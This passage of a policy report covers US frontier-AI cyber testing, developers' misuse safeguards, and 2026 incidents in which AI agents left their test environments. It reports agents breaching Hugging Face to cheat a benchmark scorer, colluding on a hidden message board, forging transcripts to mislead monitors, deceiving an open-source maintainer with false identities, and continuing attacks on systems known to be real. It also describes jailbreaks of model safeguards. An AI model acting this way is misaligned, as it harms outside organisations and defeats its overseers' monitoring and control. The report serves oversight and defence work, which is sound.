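The Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes CAISI, has only a consulting role. The order does not mention CAISI, even though CAISI already had the testing agreements and experience from more than 40 evaluations.

Section 3(a) requires the officials to develop a classified process for testing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The threshold depends only on cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered if it were poor at hacking, although CAISI might still test it under its own agreements.

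President Biden's 2023 order set a threshold that any developer could check, because it was based on the number of computing operations used in training. That measure is crude, since a small, well-trained model may be better at hacking than a larger one. Testing hacking ability directly avoids this problem, but a developer can't know the result until someone runs the test. The developer's own tests may not predict the government's results, because the developer may not know how many tokens the government will let the model use.

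The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War. Read literally, this lets the NSA director set the threshold, but it is less clear who applies it to a particular model. The NSA is the natural candidate because it would have the classified tests and knows more about hacking than most agencies. But it gathers foreign intelligence as well as defending government networks, so it has an interest in both using new exploits and getting the flaws fixed.

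Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes the benchmark as something "against which industry may assess their models". Companies can use the benchmark this way only if the government runs the tests for them or shows the tests to employees with security clearances.

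### What developers can agree to do

Under section 3(b), the officials must design a voluntary framework through which developers "would be able to" do three things:

- They can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The government must accept appropriate terms on confidentiality, security, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.
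- They can work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get early access, so that these can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order does not specify the terms on use, which would determine whether the NSA may use a company's model for its own operations during those 30 days or only test it.

The order also has no list of trusted partners and no rule for resolving disagreements about them between the developer and the government. Another clause directs CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Many of these organisations have few security staff, so early access may help them less than it helped the large technology companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

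Section 3 of the order does not require a covered model to have any particular safeguard. A developer could give the government 30 days with a model, agree on the partners, release the model to the public without a classifier, and still have followed the published text in full. If the government also expects a minimum standard of protection, that standard must be in the unpublished framework or in private conversations.

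Section 3(c) states that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The reason given in the fact sheet is that the government should work with innovators and not stifle them, in contrast to what it calls the Biden administration's top-down approach. But the clause applies only to that section, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export controls against a developer, as it did that month. Section 5 also gives no one a right to enforce the order in court, so a company could not sue to enforce the 30-day limit if the government kept its model for longer.

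### The vulnerability clearinghouse

A powerful model may find flaws faster than anyone can fix them, and several companies may scan the same program and report the same flaw. To address these problems, section 2(d) of the order gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily.

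The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate scanning so that participants don't interfere with each other, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. This could help a small hospital more than direct access to a model would, because the hospital needs a working patch and may have nobody who could write one. The government does not appear to have published anything about the clearinghouse's progress since.

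### When the 30 days begin

The 30 days in the order come before release to "other trusted partners", which would normally happen earlier than public release. Many news reports instead describe the 30 days as coming before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, refers to previews for the government before companies release models to the public.

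Claude Mythos Preview shows why it matters whether the 30 days count back from partner access or from public release. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, with no public release planned. Suppose the order had already been in force and the Project Glasswing partners got access that day. If the 30 days counted back from partner access, the government's access could have begun on 8 March. If they counted back from public release, they would never have started.

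The order does not specify when the government's 30 days would begin for developers that release a model to everyone at once, without an early round for trusted partners. This is especially a problem for open-weight models, since a developer can't recall the weights after publishing them.

The government had considered asking for more. In early May, journalists reported that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release, and a draft of the order that month set a 90-day period. Trump called off a first signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order he signed in June shortened the period to 30 days and did not include a mandatory review.

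A longer period would give testers more time, but it could also delay defenders, because trusted partners cannot start using the model to look for flaws until the government's testing period ends. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in the summer of 2026. If their developers make progress at the same rate whether or not a closed model is on the market, a 90-day wait would use up between 43% and 75% of the closed model's lead, and a 30-day wait between 14% and 25%. The shorter period is therefore easier to justify than it may look, provided the government can finish its tests in time. An agency with $10 million a year may struggle to do that, though the NSA has far greater resources.

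### The framework of August 2026

Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed basic points that were still publicly unsettled three days before the deadline: the exact review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the framework was truly voluntary.

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary AI testing framework was final and that industry partners would meet the next day to discuss it. The official gave no details of its contents. The White House did not disclose how it would measure models or when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

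Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, so the White House could publish it without declassifying anything. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. People familiar with the matter told Politico, according to Semafor, that the vetting would cover only top-tier models from US developers and exempt cheaper ones.

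If Politico's sources are right, the Chinese open-weight models that AISI tested in the summer are outside the framework. The government would see the most capable models early, but would have no agreement to preview the open-weight models that catch up a few months later.

As of 10 September, the White House had not published the framework or indicated when it might. It does not appear to have published it since. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its GPT-6 Astra model, and called the process "productive". This is the clearest public evidence that a developer has used the review. He did not say whether the NSA director's threshold was met, how long the government had the model or whether OpenAI changed anything as a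 result. Britain's AISI, by contrast, has published detailed results for the same model.

### The dispute over secrecy

Critics object that outsiders cannot judge the reviews. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Tim Harper of the center told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these issues. This matters even in a voluntary scheme, because a company's freedom to refuse depends on what officials think they could do to it afterwards. Members of Congress had already attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach in August, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) made the related argument that nobody should have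 to accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on faith in institutions.

Secrecy may also distort competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that groups from both left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview. A large company that has read the rules can plan launch dates around them and hire people with security clearances, while a newcomer may learn the rules only when it submits a model. This is hard to reconcile with the administration's claim in its fact sheet that it is "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

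The White House did not respond to CBS News' repeated requests for comment. A fuller defence came from a columnist at Semafor. He accepted that nobody would trust secret tests for medicines or cars, but he thought critics were wrong to suspect the government of hiding something important, because the science of testing AI is so young that there is little to hide. He compared it with aviation in the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and engineering to become safe. In his view, no agency can yet certify a model as safe, and the framework's real purpose is to show the government what is coming. That knowledge could help with both attack and defence in cyberspace, and a government would want to keep it private.

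The last of these arguments is a good reason to classify the benchmark. If the government published its test tasks, developers could train on them, and foreign states could learn which attacks US officials worry about. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the rest of the framework. A foreign state would gain little from knowing how long a review takes, which agency a developer should contact or how the two sides choose trusted partners. Publishing the framework would also do the government almost no harm if it contains as little as the columnist suspects.

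### One model's path through the procedure

Suppose a US developer has a model that does unusually well on the developer's own hacking tests. The developer plans to give the model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 12 April. The dates in this example are invented, but the steps follow the published order. The unpublished framework may fill some of the gaps.

| Date | Step | Where it can stall |
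|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The developer asks whether its unfinished model is covered | The developer may never ask, for instance because it plans to use the model only internally |
| 11 January | Government testers run the classified benchmark | The order sets no deadline for a result |
| 25 January | The government tells the developer that the model is covered | The developer may be unable to check the threshold, and the order provides no appeal |
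| 30 January | The government's 30 days begin | The two sides may still be negotiating confidentiality and use, or the developer may offer fewer days |
| 15 February | The developer and the government agree on trusted partners | The order has no rule for settling disagreements |
| 1 March | Trusted partners get the model | The government can ask for a delay but cannot impose one under the order |
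| 12 April | The public gets the model | The order sets no minimum time for partners to fix flaws and requires no safeguards |

Under the May draft's 90-day period, the government would have gotten access on 1 December 2026, a month before this developer asked whether the model was covered. If the 30-day period were counted back from public release, access would begin on 13 March 2027, 12 days after the trusted partners got the model.

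The model may also change during the review. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before launch, and a newer version can be much better at hacking, as AISI found with Mythos Preview. If this developer produces an improved version on 25 February, the government will have tested a version that will not be released. The order does not specify whether the developer should submit the new version or whether the 30 days start again.

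A late discovery would be harder still to handle. If testers used the model on 20 February to find a serious flaw in equipment that many water utilities run, they could pass the flaw to the clearinghouse. But the manufacturer might need longer than the remaining nine days to write a patch, and the utilities would need more time to install it. The developer could postpone the launch or release the model with a classifier that blocks this kind of attack. Officials could ask it to do either, but if it refused, they would have to let the release go ahead or find a power outside the order to stop it.

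## Safeguards against misuse by customers

Executive Order 14409 leaves the choice of safeguards to developers. Officials who ask how a company stops criminals from hacking with its model are asking about measures the company designed and mostly tested itself. Some developers let the government check these measures. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promises government partners early access to the company's most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.

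### Capability thresholds

A developer usually decides how dangerous a model is before choosing its safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyber capability, High and Critical. Both concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

A model is High if it removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of hacking. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it can do either of two harder things without a person guiding it:

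- It can develop working zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, for many well-protected critical systems.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and the 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them. A group of OpenAI leaders advises whether the safeguards are good enough, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision, in which governments have no vote.

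In February 2026, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first that OpenAI treated as High. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out Critical for its unreleased Astra model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification on 1 September. Astra scored perfectly on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

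OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, strengthened the safeguards and then judged them sufficient. It worked out what safeguards a Critical model needs while preparing to sell one, which gave it a commercial reason to avoid a strict standard.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also dated 1 September, uses different thresholds, divided into two tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still needs people for large operations. A Tier 2 model runs whole operations by itself and develops new offensive methods. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, although the model wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts at known Firefox flaws, in a test without the browser's outer defences. OpenAI's "Critical" and Anthropic's "Tier 1" may therefore describe models of fairly similar ability. The Seoul commitments let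 each company set its own thresholds, so a government can't compare models from different companies by their labels.

### Refusals, classifiers and account checks

The innermost safeguard is trained refusal, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Attackers respond with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that such tests use prompts built to defeat earlier models, so the failure rate for ordinary misuse should be lower.

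An attacker can try more than once, though. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures and some requests may never work. But the calculation shows why OpenAI also runs a harsher test, which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

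Classifiers catch some of the misuse that the model fails to refuse. Anthropic's system for Fable 5.1 works in two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic for anything related to hacking by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. A separate language model then examines the exchanges the probe flagged, and whether an exchange is blocked depends on both results. On most of Anthropic's products, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead.

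The developer also has to decide what to block. Anthropic sorts requests about security into four categories:

- **Prohibited use** helps attackers far more than defenders. Examples are ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems.
- **High-risk dual use** includes writing exploits and testing a network by breaking into it. Professionals do this every day, but Fable 5 blocks it because Anthropic can't yet tell well enough who is asking.
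- **Low-risk dual use** includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models can already find. Fable 5 allows many of these requests and blocks a large fraction.
- **Benign use** includes secure coding, installing patches and analysing logs. Fable 5's classifiers should let this through.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests as what it calls a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a harmful request that looks slightly safer than it is will still be blocked. The limits on what customers can do also change. Fable 5.1 lets any customer look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source.

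Some misuse is visible only across several conversations. Anthropic therefore keeps for 30 days all traffic on its most capable models, including business customers' traffic, and promises to use it only for safety purposes. OpenAI also looks for abuse after the fact, and if it assesses an account as higher risk, it monitors more of the account's context and makes the model refuse a wider range of requests. A company can also ban an account, but a ban achieves little if the attacker can open another account under a new name.

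Identity checks make misuse harder. OpenAI introduced them for cyber work in February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a system based on identity and trust, meant to give stronger functions to the right people. Individuals who apply now must meet requirements for identity verification and hardware security keys, according to OpenAI. The keys are physical login devices that protect against a thief who has only the password. However, identity checks don't show what a customer intends, or whether the owner of a network has agreed to a test.

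### False alarms when attackers are rare

Even a very accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people if attackers are rare. In a hypothetical example, a developer handles a million sessions a day, 100 of which belong to attackers. Its classifier flags 99% of the attackers' sessions and 1% of everyone else's, so each day it flags 99 attackers' sessions and 9,999 innocent ones.

The classifier then flags 99 attackers' sessions and 9,999 innocent ones. Only about 1% of the flagged sessions belong to an attacker. In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that are malicious, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of flagged sessions that are malicious is

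*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The developer could make the classifier less sensitive. If that cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 90%, the classifier would flag fewer innocent sessions, about 1,000 each day, but miss 10 attackers' sessions instead of 1.

Adding a second stage works better. Suppose a slower, more careful classifier re-examines the 10,098 flagged sessions, keeps the flag on 99% of the malicious ones and clears 95% of the innocent ones. About 98 malicious sessions and 500 innocent ones remain flagged, so roughly one flag in six is correct, and the two stages together miss only two malicious sessions. This assumes that the two classifiers' errors are independent.

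A developer with this many false alarms can't ban everyone it flags. Blocking one answer, or passing the request to a weaker model, does much less damage when the flag is wrong. False alarms also affect people who work in security more than other customers, because they send most of the requests that resemble attacks. If they accounted for 6,000 of the 9,999 false alarms, vetting them and moving them to a separate service would prevent more than half of these errors.

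### Three designs for trusted access

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, was the most restrictive design. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that about 40 organisations had access. Because outsiders could not reach the model to jailbreak it, Anthropic did not need a classifier that could withstand attempts by the general public. But the restriction also excluded defenders outside the group and people who wanted the model for work unrelated to security.

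Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Claude Mythos 5 had the same weights but not the cyber safeguards. It went to the Glasswing partners, a group Anthropic planned to enlarge in consultation with the US government. Both models were unavailable for more than two weeks in June after the government imposed export controls.

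The pair lets the public use the model's other skills. In hacking tests without jailbreak attempts, Fable 5.1's classifiers intervene so consistently that its results are nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. But the public now has access to a model with the full cyber capability behind those classifiers, so a serious jailbreak would expose abilities that Glasswing had kept from the public.

Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which scans a company's code and suggests patches for a person to review. It runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to all enterprise customers. These customers benefit from the model's ability to find flaws but can't direct the model as they like.

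OpenAI opened its strongest tools to more people and relied more on vetting. In April it gave its most thoroughly verified users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained for security work with fewer restrictions. By late November its programme, now called Daybreak, had three levels, according to OpenAI:

- **Standard** applies to everyone who has no approval, or who has approval but hasn't switched it on.
- **Daybreak Blue** is open to individuals and organisations for work such as analysing malware and checking patches. It reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and some other models.
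- **Daybreak Red** is for approved organisations that carry out authorised attacks on systems or controlled research into vulnerabilities. It reduces refusals on the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and gives access to specialised cyber models, although GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval.

Approved customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass their access to their own customers. Some safeguards stay on even at the Red level.

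OpenAI also released Astra's cyber functions in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that the first testers with full access included the US government and groups that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI said in September that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. At the end of November, Blue customers still had standard safeguards on Astra unless their organisation also had Red approval, so wider access had arrived more slowly or more narrowly than the September announcement suggested.

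| Design | Who gets the strongest cyber functions | What the public gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | About 40 organisations | Nothing from this model | Most defenders have to wait |
| Fable and Mythos, June 2026 | Vetted partners, through Mythos | The same model behind classifiers | A serious jailbreak would expose the full capability |
| OpenAI's Daybreak, November 2026 | Organisations with Red approval, and a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | The main models with standard safeguards | Vetting can't establish intent, and more accounts are worth stealing |

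The companies disagree partly about how long anyone can keep such abilities scarce. OpenAI argues in its cybersecurity action plan that frontier cyber capability is unlikely to remain concentrated, and wants trusted defenders throughout society to have it. The argument for this is good, since a small hospital faces many of the same attackers as a large bank. But Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, so the company would profit from the policy it recommends.

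### How well the safeguards hold

Testers have bypassed the safeguards of several leading models. In the most serious public case, AISI experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, meaning one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it got the model to produce prohibited content for every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards with each launch since then, so the result doesn't show how Astra would do.

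Fable 5 held up better. Anthropic reports that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. An outside bug bounty added more than 1,000 hours and found none either. But Anthropic disclosed at launch that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Skilled attackers with more time might have completed one. Anthropic thinks nobody can prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can notice attackers before they use one at scale.

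Three days after the launch, the US government restricted both models because of a narrower bypass. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested could write the exploit code. The researchers did get past a safeguard, but if Anthropic's results are right, an attacker would have gained almost nothing by doing so.

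Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. According to an account Anthropic published on the day the government lifted the restrictions, researchers at CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The dispute showed that companies and officials had no common way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with its Glasswing partners, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could discover it. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021, before anyone else could would have been severe. Today it would score 0 because every scanner detects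 the flaw.

A shared scale could keep officials from treating every jailbreak as an emergency. Its weakness is that a jailbreak's score falls as other models improve, even if the damage an attacker could do with it stays the same.

Anthropic hired outside testers again for Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, but could not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers got one, but only with help from another, weaker model. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use. These are good results, but Anthropic chose and published them, and a state intelligence service could spend far more than 74 hours.

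There is less evidence about how much legitimate work the safeguards block. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers biology, chemistry and copying as well as hacking, and it averages over all customers, so it is a poor guide to how often the safeguards trigger for a security engineer who works on vulnerabilities in every session. Many users complained that the safeguards were too broad. The classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report flagged even more harmless coding and debugging.

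Fable 5.1 blocks considerably less defensive work than Fable 5 did, but still more than Claude Opus 5, which is less capable at hacking. OpenAI likewise expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at first than it eventually intends, and warned that they might interrupt long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security.

Some of this overblocking is probably temporary. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update two months after launch cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. A developer that blocks broadly at launch and narrows the blocking later can learn from real traffic without first exposing the public to the full risk. In the meantime, some of defenders' legitimate requests are blocked while attackers continue their work.

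### Why open weights remove the safeguards

Almost all of these measures run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computers. Trained refusal is part of the weights, so it comes with the model, but anyone who downloads the model can retrain it until it no longer refuses. If testers later find a weakness, the developer can't fix it in copies already downloaded.

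A developer can lose control of a model's abilities even without publishing the model. Competitors can train their own models on a closed model's answers, a practice called distillation, and release the result without safeguards. This is why Fable 5 has a classifier to detect attempts to copy it.

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which roughly limits how long safeguards on closed models can help. If that gap also held for later models, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, between early August and early November 2026. They would match Astra, released on 3 September, between early January and early April 2027. The estimate rests on only two models, and an unusually large advance such as Mythos Preview could take longer to match.

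Open-weight models already match closed ones on less demanding work. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, was one of the eight models that reproduced Fable 5's exploit demonstration. Blocking that task on Fable 5 inconveniences honest programmers and leaves attackers with a free alternative. Safeguards are more useful when they block what only the newest closed models can do, because attackers have no alternative yet.

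## Safeguards on the developer's own systems

Refusals, classifiers and identity checks control customers' use of a model. They do little about two dangers inside the company. A model may break into outside systems while its developer is training or testing it, often with those safeguards deliberately weakened, and someone may steal the model's weights. Governments have asked companies to protect weights since 2023, but they seem to have paid much less attention to intrusions by models until the summer of 2026.

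### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal hacking tests on several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls meant to cut them off from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from an internal-only research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

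OpenAI had tried to keep the agents isolated from each other. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that about 1,200 of them still exchanged about 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. By 10 July one agent had found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them with the others. The agents were eventually able to run their own code on several of the company's servers.

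The agents seem to have attacked in order to cheat on a hacking benchmark. They were trying to fool its automated scorer, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes the attack as part of their research into how to do that. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress blamed roughly 200 test tasks that were impossible to solve. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) as of security.

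CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs of models breaking out of their test environments, or failed to act on them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, cites a conference talk by OpenAI for how the company learned that it was responsible: it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July.

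OpenAI then invited two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their remit excluded the weeks in which the behaviour developed. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the events, because reading the records by hand would have taken too long. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one.

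OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the guardrails on the company's products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a suitable way to detect it but was not using it on its own research. However, this is OpenAI's own judgement after the event. The agents had also worked out how to forge, edit or delete their transcripts, which could mislead any monitor that depends on those transcripts.

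### Breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking tests and reported in late July that it had found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation (Help Net Security, *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*, 2026). The test environment, provided by the private firm Irregular, should have been sealed but was misconfigured. Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, so it treated the systems it reached as part of the exercise.

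The three models reacted differently once there were signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and kept attacking.
- Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then talked itself back into believing that it was in a simulation.
- A newer research prototype concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

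Three incidents in 141,006 tests is about one in 47,000. That rate reflects the test environments as much as the models, because a model in a properly sealed environment could not have reached anyone, however badly it behaved. OpenAI's models also got out of their test environment through a configuration error at Irregular, so weak containment at a single contractor affected two developers.

In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) put Anthropic's total at four cases by the end of September. Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had reached beyond its test environment during testing. Google took roughly four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*.

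In all, these four companies disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised action between July and October, and about half of them affected an outside party. The affected systems included Australia's Medicare portal and 15 systems that installed a malicious software package. One of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police. An executive at the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar, thinks the true number of cases is over 80. That figure is his own tally, and his company could gain business from such worries.

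### The UK institute's own incident

On 4 August, government testers at AISI also reported that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in the real world during a hacking test in July. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

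In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and used false identities to press an open-source project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. AISI found no resulting harm, but the extent of the deception surprised its researchers, who had not prompted the agent to deceive. They were unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

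AISI's proportion, about 8% of runs, is hardly comparable with Anthropic's, which is thousands of times lower. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters to see what an attacker could do with them. Nothing escaped from a sealed environment, and the result does not show how often ordinary products fail.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest hacking tests, and on 1 October it said it could resume most of its work. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of its test design. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work.

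### Isolating, watching and stopping agents

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. In the spring, five countries had already issued guidance on deploying agents, though National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the October practices the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of such agents. CISA says the new practices are mainly for "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.

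Four weeks later Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Securing AI testing environments*, which is also voluntary and covers testing models for hacking ability. Six companies had already agreed in the White House accord in September to ensure that their models do not hack systems in unintended ways, but the October and November guidance gives much more detail on how to do this.

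**Isolation.** The US agencies want operators to give an agent only the access its task requires, on machines they use once and discard. The agent should be able to reach only approved addresses, through a monitored gateway. Operators should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in these defences. The Australian agency adds that login credentials should expire quickly, and warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic's incidents show why, because the prompt was wrong and two of the three models carried on after seeing signs that their targets were real.

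**Monitoring.** The US agencies ask operators to monitor the model and its reasoning, the software around it, the computers it runs on and the network. They also ask operators to make sure that agents cannot touch the monitors or their logs, and to plant canaries, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent reaches somewhere it should not be. OpenAI has promised more monitoring of its models' chains of thought, the text in which they reason step by step.

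Detection may be the weakest safeguard. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that companies locked their systems down quickly after the summer but that their ability to detect a loss of control has lagged behind. The Philadelphia tip supports her argument, since it went undetected for 72 days. The TechRadar article points out that the US practices omit monitoring of the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act on someone else's system. The owner of that system has its own logs, which are useful evidence because the agent did not write them.

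**Authority to stop.** The US practices call for automatic shutdown of a run that goes wrong and a pause for similar agents. The shutdown policy should also take effect if a monitor fails or an agent tampers with it. Automation matters because agents act quickly. If all 70,000 messages in the Hugging Face case had fallen within the seven days that METR examined, the agents would have sent an average of about seven a minute. Participants in a NIST workshop also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

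The Australian agency asks operators to rehearse emergency shutdowns. OpenAI has promised to pause some activity when its staff cannot quickly resolve a security alert. Under the US practices, a company's senior leaders decide whether the risk is low enough to start or resume a run, and no outside official has a say.

Before restarting, the company should check that its new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's actions. It should also avoid fixes that make future misbehaviour harder to detect. During training, for example, penalising only the misbehaviour that the developer notices may teach the model to hide it.

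### Protecting the weights

Several government documents call for companies to secure model weights, but few specify how strong that security should be. The 2023 White House commitments do not specify which outside attackers companies should be able to keep out. NIST's draft guidance on misuse comes closer by recommending that developers assess their security against the attackers they worry about.

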